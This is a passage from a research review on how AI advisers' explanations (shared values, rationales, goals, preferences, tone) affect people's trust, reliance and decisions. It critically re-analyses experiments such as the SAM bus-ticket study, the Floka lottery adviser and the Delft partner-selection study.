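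The fairest test of shared reasons compares the fully aligned adviser with the decision-aligned one, because both recommend the same thing. The difference was only 1.9 points (p = 0.54). People may not care much whose values an argument appeals to, or they may not have noticed that the reasons differed, since caring for Maya and seeming reliable to her are easy to confuse. When the replies were tested beforehand on other people, these readers identified the intended value in 94% of single replies. But when they compared two replies with the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

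The reason-aligned adviser's popularity is hard to interpret because there was no fourth adviser that opposed the value-favoured option by appealing to the other value. Every reply that opposed that option also appealed to the participant's preferred value. If people mainly wanted to hear the other side, they should also have liked the fourth adviser, perhaps even more, since they were least likely to have thought of its argument themselves, whereas if shared reasons mattered, they should have liked it less than the reason-aligned one.

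Participants' explanations give little support to the idea that they wanted to hear the opposing view. The researchers analysed 95 people's explanations of their overall favourite adviser. Of these people, 31 said that the adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices. Another 18 praised it for considering several sides fairly, but only 5 of them had chosen the reason-aligned adviser, while 11 had chosen the decision-aligned one.

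Some participants may not have seen the reason-aligned adviser as an opponent. Participants never said what they would do, so the researchers inferred it from the values questionnaire. In another dilemma, a pianist's friend expects her to play for free at charity events, although the friend pays other performers. The researchers assumed that a participant who ranks benevolence above achievement would favour playing for free. But such a person could easily think that the pianist should charge a fee. The reason-aligned adviser also recommends this, arguing that honesty now will prevent resentment later.

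This could affect many of the results, because 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success. In the four dilemmas where these values conflicted, the reason-aligned adviser therefore usually gave them a caring reason to do what suited them better, such as taking the better-paid job or staying home from the party. Its advantage was also larger in these dilemmas than in the other four, which were about independence and stability. Participants may have liked advice that let them put themselves first with a clear conscience. Asking them for their own decision before showing them advice would help distinguish this explanation from an interest in disagreement.

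### From asking an adviser to letting it act

In the last part of the study, participants considered new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 between charities or choosing between job candidates, they said which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends who had asked them for advice, and this time they could refuse all three advisers.

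| Role | Refused every adviser | Fully aligned minus reason-aligned (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | not possible | −8.3 | −13.7 to −2.7 |
| Consult on a new task | 12% | +6.7 | −2.8 to +16.1 |
| Draft a message | 27% | +8.9 | −2.3 to +20.1 |
| Act on the person's behalf | 38% | +1.6 | −9.6 to +12.9 |

Across the new tasks combined, preferences shifted 12.9 points from the reason-aligned adviser towards the fully aligned one (p = 0.001). But none of the differences between advisers on these tasks was significant, so people no longer preferred the reason-aligned adviser but did not clearly prefer another.

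Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it will act for them, but the results don't fit this explanation well. The change had already appeared when participants were only consulting an adviser, which gives it no more power than asking it about a dilemma. The fully aligned adviser also had almost no advantage when it would act alone, which is when sharing the person's decisions should matter most.

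A simpler explanation is that participants could read the advisers' replies in the first part but had only a general impression of each adviser in the second. Someone might pick the reason-aligned adviser because it gave a good argument about Maya's party, without knowing how it would judge job candidates. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and the available information changed along with the adviser's role.

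The rise in refusals is firmer evidence. Participants saw the same six tasks for consulting and acting, and they refused every adviser 26 percentage points more often for acting than for consulting (95% interval 19.8 to 32.2). Drafting involved different tasks, so its 27% refusal rate is harder to compare. People who ranked one value far above the other were also more likely to refuse an adviser for consulting and drafting, even though the advisers were built around their own values.

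All these choices were hypothetical, so no adviser sent a message or gave away money, and participants lost nothing by refusing help that would have saved them work. The two questions about each task also appeared on the same screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently. In real use, someone short of time might let an AI send an apology, or might become more cautious after it had once sent the wrong thing. The study is evidence of a difference in stated willingness, but it doesn't show that people would refuse 38% of the time in practice.

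### Judging a decision without a right answer

None of these experiments shows whether the advice led to better decisions, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy.

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the best treatment often depends on what the patient wants. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, a 2013 review of measures from 86 trials, divides decision quality into knowledge, realistic expectations, and agreement between the patient's values and choice. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (2026) cites similar definitions, in which a good decision is informed and consistent with the patient's values.

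*An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid* (2019), a trial plan on knee replacement, defines a good decision as one in which the patient knows enough about the likely results and the choice matches the patient's values. The trial compares the share of good decisions with and without the decision aid. Suppose a patient knows how many people still have pain after the operation and cares most about avoiding surgery. Declining would be a good decision for her, while a patient with the same knee who cares most about walking without pain might be right to accept.

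Studies of moral advice need a more specific measure of values than Park and colleagues' questionnaire, because in their own replies, care for Maya can support both going to the party and staying home. To judge whether a choice fits someone's values, researchers would have to ask what matters to that person in this situation, such as how hurt Maya would be or how much the presentation counts. They should ask before giving advice, because people may otherwise adjust their stated values to fit the recommendation.

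Researchers can also test whether a person's choices are consistent. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proposes setting an explicit standard of good decision-making and measuring how far choices respond to probabilities, values and trade-offs as that standard requires. For example, someone who accepts an operation with a 60% chance of success should not refuse it at 90% if nothing else has changed. Researchers don't need to know the correct choices to use this test, but the score depends on the chosen standard and the statistical model used to apply it.

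Because participants were randomly assigned to opposite advice, the footbridge results can also be used to estimate the minimum share who judged against their own view. Suppose everyone has a settled view based on their own values, and half would approve of pushing the stranger. After ChatGPT argued in favour, 70% approved, so at least 20% of that group judged against their own view. After it argued against, 27% approved, so at least 23% of the other group did. If more than half would approve on their own, the first figure falls and the second rises by the same amount, so the two always add up to at least 43%, an average of at least 21.5% across the two groups.

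This minimum depends on people having a settled view. Someone who is undecided can follow either recommendation without going against their values. A good argument can also give someone good reason to change their mind, but that explanation is less convincing here, because people followed the advice just as readily without an argument.

Asking people whether advice affected them is unreliable. In an earlier experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements they said they would have made alone differed depending on the advice they had received. The analysis included only the 41% of participants who had paid enough attention to correctly identify both their adviser and its advice.

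Checking whether a decision lasts is more informative. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found that people moved towards a robot's recommendation but often went back towards their initial preferences when they heard a different recommendation. A choice that changes with each new adviser probably doesn't reflect considered values. But stability alone doesn't show that a choice reflects them, since people can also stick to a choice out of stubbornness or because they don't know an important fact.

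If researchers measure values only before the advice, they may mistake an improvement for a failure. An adviser might persuade a selfish person to take a friend's fear of being abandoned seriously, and the new choice would then no longer match the person's original values. Researchers could ask about values again some days later, after participants have heard the best case for each side. If the person still endorses the new priority and can explain why, the advice may have improved the decision. Even then, the measure shows only that the choice fits the person's new values, and the choice could still be morally wrong.

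## Beliefs, goals and preferences compared as explanations of the same action

Most of the experiments so far compared one kind of explanation with no explanation, or with another version of the same kind. To compare different kinds, researchers need a single action that has a belief, a goal and a preference behind it. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents provide such actions. These programs decide what to do using three kinds of data: beliefs about the current situation, desires (the agent's goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The names come from everyday psychology, but the design doesn't require the program to have a mind.

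*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes how such an agent can explain its actions in the terms people use to explain their own. It builds on the work of Bertram Malle, who argues that people give three types of reason for their actions: beliefs, desires and "valuings". A valuing expresses a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome, such as a liking for snow. In the program, it is a preference for one option over another.

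### One bus ticket, explained in several ways

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) uses the example of SAM, an imaginary phone assistant that can act on its own initiative. Its user can walk home, cycle if a bicycle is available, or take the bus if there is money for a ticket. The user usually walks or cycles, and is surprised one day when SAM buys a bus ticket.

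The agent's options form a tree. At the top is the goal of getting the user home, below it are the three ways of doing so, and below the bus option are its steps, buying a ticket and catching the bus. To explain the purchase, the program collects four kinds of element:

1. Desires are the goals that the step serves. The program includes "catch the bus" but leaves out "get home", because the more specific goal is more informative.
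2. Beliefs are the conditions that made the chosen option possible (there was money) or ruled out another option (there was no bicycle).
3. Valuings cover the options that were possible but that the agent didn't choose. Walking was possible, so SAM must have preferred the bus.
4. Links connect the step to a later one that depends on it. Nobody can take the bus without a ticket.

The explanation therefore depends on which alternatives are available. If a bicycle had been available, the explanation would omit the belief about it and include a preference for the bus over both walking and cycling.

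| Element | Explanation of the ticket | Closest kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | There was no bicycle, and there was money for the bus | Rationale |
| Desire | SAM had the goal of letting the user catch the bus | Plan justification |
| Link | The user needs a ticket to take the bus | Plan justification |
| Valuing | The bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes speed matters most to the user | Value disclosure |

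The match is only approximate. A desire or a link shows what a step is for, but a plan justification may also have to show that other plans were impossible or worse, which requires beliefs and valuings. SAM's valuing includes the fact that the bus is faster than walking, which would be a rationale by itself. The valuing also states the user's priority, as SAM understands it, not SAM's own. It concerns a single choice, whereas the charts in Gao and colleagues' essay experiment described an AI's values in general. Results about valuings are therefore only indirect evidence about general value disclosures.

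An agent that really works this way can give faithful explanations because it draws them from the same tree it used to choose its actions. If a language model writes a belief, a goal and a preference after the fact, they may not be the real reasons for the action.

### Which explanation of the ticket people preferred

Winikoff and Sidorenko showed 74 people, many of them students, five explanations of SAM's purchase in random order. Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each one was, then ranked all five.

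| What the explanation contained | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuings | Top |
| Beliefs, desires, valuings and links | Middle |
| Valuings only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Bottom |
| Beliefs and desires | Bottom |

Explanations in the same position did not differ significantly. In a statistical model of the rankings, including a valuing multiplied by about 11 the odds that people would prefer an explanation. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, but these two effects did not differ significantly. Links cut the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation included them, so people may have disliked its length instead.

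The large effect of valuings may be partly due to the example. The user wants to know why SAM chose the bus over walking or cycling. The missing bicycle rules out cycling, but no belief rules out walking, and the goal of catching the bus doesn't explain why SAM preferred it to walking. Only the three explanations with a valuing answered the whole question. Perhaps people wanted a complete answer more than they wanted to hear preferences. Researchers could test this by adding a flooded footpath to the story, so that beliefs alone would rule out both alternatives.

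An earlier survey of 109 people, which Winikoff and colleagues summarise, supports this reading. People ranked five explanations of why an agent had fetched coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. They favoured two. One made a specific comparison, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The other added a belief to a vague claim, as in "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money", where the belief rules out the shop. The vague claim alone came last in two of the three groups. It did better in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, because the coffee there really was the best and so the claim explained the choice.

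Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that explanations with only a single belief or desire, like those some earlier systems gave, are too short. People preferred explanations that included both beliefs and valuings to explanations with only one of the two. But explanations with beliefs and desires ranked no higher than those with beliefs alone, and the explanation with all four elements ranked no higher than the one with only valuings.

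The survey can't show which kind of explanation produces the most trust. Participants saw all five explanations before answering one question about whether they trusted SAM because it could explain itself.

### Full, contrastive and no explanation

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a 2026 experiment in which trust was a main outcome. Its author, Winikoff, extended the program to answer questions of the form "Why did you do this instead of that?" As with the robot routes discussed earlier, a contrast narrows what the agent needs to explain.

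Suppose an agent has picked up its own staff card to use the coffee machine in an office kitchen. If someone just asks why, the program lists six factors:

- it wanted coffee from the kitchen
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- a colleague with a better machine was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred the kitchen to the shop

If someone asks why the program took its own card instead of a colleague's, it lists only two of the six factors in its full explanation, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The other four explain why it chose the kitchen, which the person asking takes for granted. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical length of contrastive explanations like this one stayed roughly constant once full explanations had more than ten factors.

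The experiment's analysis included 104 people, in three groups of about 35. They read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone, with either a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation. The table shows each group's median trust on a five-point scale.

| System | No explanation | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
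| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

(One passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest in their rows either way.)

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Trust with no explanation did not differ significantly from trust with either kind. For two of the six actions, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw a full one. People with more general trust in technology also tended to trust the robot and the drone more (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.38).

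Full and contrastive explanations did not differ significantly in rated quality for any action. Contrastive explanations raised self-rated understanding for one of six actions (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time even if there were no real effect.

At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations of each action. They preferred the contrastive version for two actions and the full version for two, with no clear preference for the others. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, they preferred the contrastive explanation, which was only that the robot had no mixer. The full version added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which participants already knew.

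When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but not why it flipped it at that moment. People preferred the full explanation, which was the only one to include the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation may disappoint people who never expected the alternative it refers to.

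The explanation about the missing mixer contains only one belief, so a one-factor explanation can be enough if it answers the question people have.

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations reduced trust because they were too long or complex. But they also all mentioned goals, while the contrastive explanations contained only beliefs. Two of the drone's full explanations also seem to contain a mistake, since they cited a task to guide a rescuer when the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. This could have lowered trust in the drone regardless of length. Neither type of explanation included valuings, so the experiment doesn't test the main finding of the 2023 survey.

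### Goals in explanations of driving

In a study of self-driving cars, explanations that mentioned goals tended to get higher ratings. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch short animations of traffic and write explanations of what a blue car did. They used different prompts to ask why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently.

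Another 382 people rated how much each of these explanations concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the actions of other traffic, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated its quality and whether it let them judge when to trust the car. This last question measures how useful the explanation is, not willingness to depend on the car, because someone could answer yes after learning that the car was unsafe.

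The best predictor of both ratings was how much people thought an explanation mentioned goals, desires or intentions. However, the same people judged the content and the quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have answered every question about it more generously. Quality ratings did not differ detectably between explanations written about a "self-driving car" and those written about a "car".

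The researchers controlled the prompts, and the prompts' effects give less reason to favour goals. Explanations written for the goal prompt were of slightly higher quality than explanations of what would have changed the car's behaviour (a coefficient of 0.09), but explanations about influences had almost the same advantage (0.10). For trust, both coefficients were 0.04, and the 95% interval for the goal prompt included zero.

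The prompts also didn't separate the kinds of explanation cleanly, since 73% of the texts contained at least two. In one animation, the car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians. One answer to the goal prompt was that the car did this to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. That answer scored 4.8 out of 5 for quality, but it could also count as a value disclosure. An answer about influences, which cited the pedestrians and the sharp turn, scored 4.78.

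The pancake and driving studies may have produced different results because of what participants already knew. The people who rated the driving explanations did not know where the car was going, so a stated goal could give them new information, whereas everyone in the pancake experiment knew the robot was making pancakes. In the SAM survey, the valuing supplied the missing reason not to walk. People may prefer whichever element gives them information they lack, but none of these studies varied what participants knew beforehand.

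### From preferences to decisions

These studies measured preference, perceived quality and trust. Their main limitation is that participants never had to accept or reject an action that might be wrong, so the results don't show which kind of explanation leads to better decisions.

An older experiment, reported in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019), recorded the behaviour of children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used a health app with a virtual robot for about three months. The children alternated between explanations based on beliefs and goals, explanations based on emotions, and no explanation. They followed the robot's suggestions for tasks, such as watching a video about diabetes, more often when it gave no explanation. The researchers found no other effects of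 the explanations. According to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, the researchers speculated that information the children already knew might have made them less likely to follow the suggestions. If so, skipping a task could sometimes have been sensible, but counting how often children followed suggestions can't show this.

SAM's ticket could be used to test decisions if users had to keep or cancel it. Suppose SAM has overlooked a bicycle in the shed. A user who reads that there was no bicycle can catch the mistake, but one who reads only that the bus is faster than walking probably can't. If SAM has wrongly assumed that the user cares most about speed, an explanation stating that preference would reveal the error, while one stating the belief about the bicycle wouldn't. If SAM's goal was to get the user home but the user is going to a friend's house, stating the goal would reveal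 the error. The most useful kind of explanation would then depend on which mistakes the system tends to make, so a fair experiment would need equal numbers of mistaken beliefs, goals and preferences, and explanations of equal length.

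## Whether a system that explains itself seems more sociable

People who give reasons for their actions often seem more considerate than people who don't. An AI system that explains itself might also make a better impression, even if its explanations don't improve anyone's decisions. To find out, researchers have to measure that impression and then check whether it changes how people use the system's advice.

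### Sociability, likeability, warmth and human-likeness

Researchers usually measure perceived sociability with statements from the Almere questionnaire, which Marcel Heerink and colleagues published in 2010 to study whether older people would accept robots and on-screen characters as helpers. Participants rate how far they agree that the robot is nice, is pleasant to interact with, is a pleasant conversational partner, and understands them.

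| Impression | What it concerns | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | Whether the system can behave socially | It is a pleasant conversational partner |
| Likeability | Whether people like it | Unfriendly to friendly |
| Human-likeness | Whether it resembles a person | Machinelike to humanlike |
| Liveliness | Whether it seems alive and active | Stagnant to lively |
| Warmth | Whether it means well | It wants what is best for me |

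The items for likeability, human-likeness and liveliness come from the Godspeed questionnaire, a common set of rating scales for robots. Sociability overlaps with likeability, since both scales include ratings of how nice and pleasant the robot is. It is easier to distinguish from warmth, because a dishonest person can still be good company.

### Two robots playing a board game

Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 92 people videos of two simulated robots, one red and one blue, playing a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. Both robots chose their moves with the same program. One group saw the red robot explain its moves, another saw the blue robot explain its moves, and a third saw neither robot do so. A robot that didn't explain its moves only announced them. A typical explanation was that the robot had blocked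 its opponent from winning part of the board. A separate program produced the explanations from 12 hand-written rules after the robot had chosen its move, so they did not necessarily give the real reason for the choice.

Each participant watched three short clips, bet after each one on which robot would win, and then rated both robots. The explaining robots seemed more human-like than their opponents (12.4 against 11.0 on a scale that normally runs from 5 to 25, p = 0.043). When compared with robots that only announced their moves, they seemed significantly livelier than the blue robot but not the red one.

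Ambsdorf and colleagues find it unsurprising that the explaining robot seemed livelier, because it also talked more. They could have separated the effect of explaining from the effect of talking more by having the other robot describe the board at equal length without giving reasons.

Explaining its moves made no significant difference to how intelligent, competent or safe a robot seemed. Likeability depended more on which robot it was. The red robot scored about 17 whether or not it explained its moves. The blue robot scored 14.6 when it only announced its moves while its opponent explained its own, and explaining did not raise its score significantly. The robots differed in colour and seat, and slightly in voice pitch, any of which could have made people prefer the red one.

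Red also attracted most of the bets, with 61% when neither robot explained its moves, 56% when blue did and 54% when red did. Explaining therefore didn't reliably win a robot more bets. With only about 30 people per group, though, the experiment could have missed moderate effects on any of these measures.

### Rationales that sound like a player's thoughts

An earlier project tried to make an AI's rationales sound human. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, asked 60 people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and to explain each move after making it. They then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these explanations to turn a position and a move into a rationale, for example that the frog moved left so it could jump onto the next log.

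Another 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from the network, the best remark by a human player, and a remark picked at random. Participants rated how human each rationale seemed, how well it justified the move, how understandable it was and how much confidence it gave them. They rated the network's rationales higher than the random ones on every question, but lower than the best human ones.

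However, the random remarks also came from humans. People seem to have judged how human-like a rationale was partly by whether it made sense in the situation. Some also took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors.

In a second study, 48 people had more confidence in an agent whose rationales covered the whole board, and 15 had more confidence in one that mentioned only the frog's immediate surroundings. Neither study included an agent that gave no reasons, so they can't show whether explaining made the agent seem more sociable. The moves in the first study came from human players, so the network's rationales could not have faithfully reported an AI's decisions.

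A follow-up, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), did include robots that gave no reasons. Three robots made identical journeys past boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. One gave reasons for its moves, one only announced each move, and one displayed the unlabelled numbers its program used to rank possible moves. Ninety-six students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI training ranked the robots on five qualities.

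Both the students and the people without AI training ranked the robot with rationales as friendlier than the one that announced its moves (p < 0.001). The students also ranked it higher on intelligence, understandability, their confidence in it and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. The people without AI training showed no significant preference between these two robots on those four measures.

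The robot that displayed numbers ranked last on friendliness in both groups, although its display was the only one that came directly from the decision process. A more faithful explanation can therefore seem less friendly than an invented one. The students still ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand.

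It isn't clear why rationales made a robot seem friendlier here but not more likeable in the board game. Participants here had to rank the robots without ties, which can reveal differences too small to appear in separate ratings. The wording may also have mattered, since a robot that says it must "wait patiently" for a gap between boulders sounds gentler than one that talks about blocking an opponent. Each robot also kept its own colour throughout, so colour could have contributed. In both studies people only watched videos, so they had little basis for answering the Almere items, which are about whether a robot would be good to talk to and would understand them.

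### Advice about lotteries from an animated head

The people watching these robots received no advice, but the 742 participants in an experiment reported in *Humans in XAI* (2024) did. Their adviser was Floka, an animated robot head whose designers gave it large eyes and a small chin to make it look trustworthy. Participants answered questions about their attitude to risk and chose how much risk to take in a lottery that paid up to 3.85 euros. Floka then recommended a level of risk that a program had calculated from their answers, and they chose again.

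| Version | What Floka added to the advice | Moved towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only that it had used their personality profile | 50.7% |
| Transparent | Every answer it had used, and the effect of each | 58.1% |
| Guided | Three points selected from their answers | 61.5% |
| Emotional | That their mood might have biased their first choice | 60.6% |
| Authoritarian | "Another decision is inappropriate!" | 57.9% |

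The percentages exclude people whose first choice already matched the advice. After adjustment for first choice, age, education and other factors, people who got the guided explanation were 11 percentage points more likely to move towards the advice than people who got no explanation. The other versions did not differ significantly from no explanation. The paper concludes that only guided explanations increased reliance.

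But the emotional version did almost as well as the guided one, so there is little reason to treat them differently. In the four groups that got some addition to the advice, 59.5% of people moved towards the advice, 8.8 percentage points more than in the group that got the advice alone. The 95% interval for this difference is from just below zero to about 18 points. An order that included no reason worked about as well as a full account of the calculation, so the extra reliance may have had little to do with the content of the additions.

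The experiment can't show whether Floka's social appearance mattered, because all participants saw the same face and the researchers didn't measure how sociable Floka seemed. Following the advice didn't necessarily improve a decision, since the recommended level of risk was only an estimate of what suited each person.

Trust seemed to move in the opposite direction from reliance. People without an explanation reported more trust than those with the guided, emotional or authoritarian version, both among those who followed the advice and among those who rejected it. This pattern could arise even if the explanations changed nobody's trust, so it does not show that they reduced it.

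Suppose five people's trust in Floka is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. Only the people at 5 and 6 follow its advice without an explanation, but the person at 4 also follows it when there is one.

| | Average trust of followers | Average trust of rejecters |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| With explanation | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Both averages fall by half a point because someone with middling trust has moved from one group to the other. To find out whether explanations affect trust, researchers would have to compare everyone who got an explanation with everyone who didn't. The same problem also affects the paper's finding that, among people who moved towards the advice, those without an explanation ended up closest to it. Explanations may have persuaded some hesitant people to move part of the way towards it.

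### Social ability and intelligence as predictors of reliance

A study at Delft University of Technology and other Dutch universities measured social impressions and reliance in the same people. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to describe their ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among competence, trustworthiness, sociability and attractiveness. The tasks were a money game that depended on the partner's honesty and a set of puzzles that depended on the partner's intelligence.

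Participants made a first attempt, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their answer. One group saw only the recommended points, another also saw a rationale, and a third saw general information about which traits mattered. Participants also rated the AI's social and intellectual ability. The table compares the first two groups.

| | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived social ability (1–7) | 4.38 | 4.92 |
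| Perceived intellectual ability (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.61 |
| Relied on the advice, money game | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Relied on the advice, puzzles | 27.1% | 33.3% |

The rationale went with higher ratings of both abilities but with little change in reliance. Even the 6-point difference for the puzzles is only about as large as its standard error. (The third group isn't comparable on reliance, because its advice contained no numbers and the researchers had to score it by a different rule.)

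Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues then estimated how well each impression predicted reliance with the other held constant. People who thought the AI more intelligent relied on it more in both tasks. People who thought it more socially able relied on it less, although this was statistically significant only for the money game (standardised coefficient −0.35). The researchers suggest that a socially skilled AI may seem too much like another human judge for people to defer to it, but they did not test this.

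The negative coefficient doesn't mean that people who found the AI socially able relied on it less overall. Someone who thinks an AI is good at one thing probably thinks it is good at others. For the money game, the paper's indirect effects imply a coefficient of about 0.44 for intelligence. (The 0.25 it prints seems to be a copying error, since the same coefficient and test statistic also appear for a different effect.) If the two impressions correlated at 0.7, for example, the overall association between social ability and reliance would be

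−0.35 + 0.7 × 0.44 ≈ −0.04

which is practically zero. The researchers also didn't vary either impression directly, so people who liked the advice may have rated the AI as more intelligent for that reason.

The study provides little evidence about trust. Answers to the trust questions correlated with ratings of intelligence at 0.92 or higher, so the researchers could not separate the two and dropped trust from the model.

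### Warmth as a statement of intent

Warmth had a much larger effect in a game where the AI could keep people's money. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), 400 Americans each had 10 tokens and chose how many to send to another player. The experimenter tripled the tokens they sent, and the other player could return any amount or nothing.

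Participants learned that the other player was either a human or an AI agent, with a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. In the warm version, the player was a "partner" who "wants what's best for you", and in the cold version an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". The table shows the average number of tokens sent.

| Other player | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

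Participants sent fewer tokens to cold players than to warm ones, and the drop was about twice as large for the AI agent as for the human (p = 0.04 for the difference). Skill mattered less, as participants sent 5.56 tokens to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected skill to matter more than warmth for AI. They call the number of tokens sent a measure of trust, but it records behaviour and is closer to reliance.

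This result is compatible with the Delft study. Players in the token game never heard the agent speak, so they judged its warmth from a description of its intentions rather than from its manner. That description works like a short value disclosure. People can learn from it whose interests the agent will serve, as they could from similar values in the hostage-rescue study. It makes sense to send less to a player who wants the best for itself, however pleasant that player is. The adviser in the Delft study had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so the main risk was that it might be wrong, and people had more reason to care about its intelligence.

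### Friendly tone and useful content

A friendly explanation may also contain different information from an unfriendly one, so researchers have to vary tone and content separately. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) did this in *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, a study of 70 Americans aged 60 to 83. Participants saw and heard illustrated scenes in which Robin, a fictional voice assistant, gave a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained it. Half heard an agreeable Robin and half a less agreeable one. Everyone heard some explanations based on home sensor readings and others based on earlier conversations. For example, Robin could explain a stove warning by citing the kitchen temperature or the user's earlier remark about forgetting to turn the stove off.

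The agreeable Robin scored higher on likeability (a median of 4.25 against 3.40 out of 5), empathy (59 against 38 out of 100) and trust (3.75 against 3.35 out of 5). It did not seem more intelligent (p = 0.72). Explanations based on sensor readings scored higher on both perceived intelligence and likeability than those based on past conversations, so the content of an explanation, as well as its tone, can make a system more likeable.

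Tone mattered less in emergencies. People still found the agreeable Robin more likeable and empathetic, but they no longer trusted it significantly more.

Some of the difference may have come from people disliking rudeness. Participants complained of "unnecessary digs" from the less agreeable Robin, though on average they rated its agreeableness near the middle of the scale. More agreeable participants liked that version less, but participants' own agreeableness had no detectable effect on how they rated the friendlier one. Comparing both versions with a neutral Robin would show whether friendliness helps or rudeness hurts.

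People also said they would rely more on the agreeable Robin, but Mathur and colleagues measured this by questionnaire, and nobody had to act on an alert. These answers may not predict behaviour, especially since stronger rhetoric did not increase reliance further when Marusich and colleagues had people make real predictions.

### Social experience among software agents

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tested explanations based on values with 200 simulated software agents and no human participants, so it doesn't show whether such explanations make a system seem more sociable to people. The agents met in places such as offices and hospitals during a pandemic. Each agent decided whether to wear a mask and gave the agent it met a rationale. Half the agents valued only health and half only freedom. An agent accepted a rationale if its own rules,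 updated with the new information, led to the same choice.

The researchers compared three societies of agents. Agents in the first shared everything they knew about the situation, those in the second shared the rules behind their choice, and those in the third left out private facts unrelated to either agent's values. The researchers scored "social experience" from −3 to 3, combining an agent's own payoff with the approval or disapproval of others. The average score was 0.59 in the first society, 0.62 in the second and 0.70 in the third. The share of accepted rationales was 58%, 58% and 60%, respectively.

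The researchers set the payoffs themselves, and no agent formed an impression of another as pleasant or kind. All three societies also used rationales, so the simulation doesn't compare explaining with not explaining. It does suggest testing how people react to explanations that leave out private facts. In an example from Tzeng and colleagues, an office worker doesn't wear a mask because it aggravates her eczema, but she tells a colleague who cares about health only that the risk of infection is low. People might find an assistant tactful if it did the same, but they might also feel misled if they later learned what it had left out.

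## Designing a fair comparison and judging what it establishes

None of the experiments described so far compared how well different people decide when the same advice comes with a rationale, a plan justification or a value disclosure. To learn which kind of explanation helps most, researchers have to keep everything else the same, including the cases, the advice, the amount of text and what participants can look up. The clinic's choice of a replacement scanner can serve as the task, with a few additions.

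### A task with three kinds of mistake

Participants play the clinic's manager. In each case, they choose between buying scanner A now and leasing scanner B until a grant arrives. They have a short file with the service contracts, a letter about the grant, and a statement of how the clinic weighs waiting times against cost. The correct answer is the affordable offer that best fits the clinic's priorities.

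The assistant can be a simple program. It rates each affordable offer from 0 to 10 on waiting times and on cost, then calculates

score = w × waiting-time rating + (1 − w) × cost rating

where w is the weight it gives to waiting times. It recommends the offer with the higher score. The rationale reports the facts behind the ratings, the plan justification reports the payment schedule, and the value disclosure reports the weight. All three are therefore faithful, though none covers the whole calculation. If a language model wrote the explanations instead, one kind might do better just because it happened to be more faithful.

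Suppose the clinic gives waiting times a weight of 0.3. Scanner A rates 8 on waiting times and 4 on cost, and scanner B rates 5 and 8, so B is the right choice. Changing one item in the assistant's data makes the assistant recommend A.

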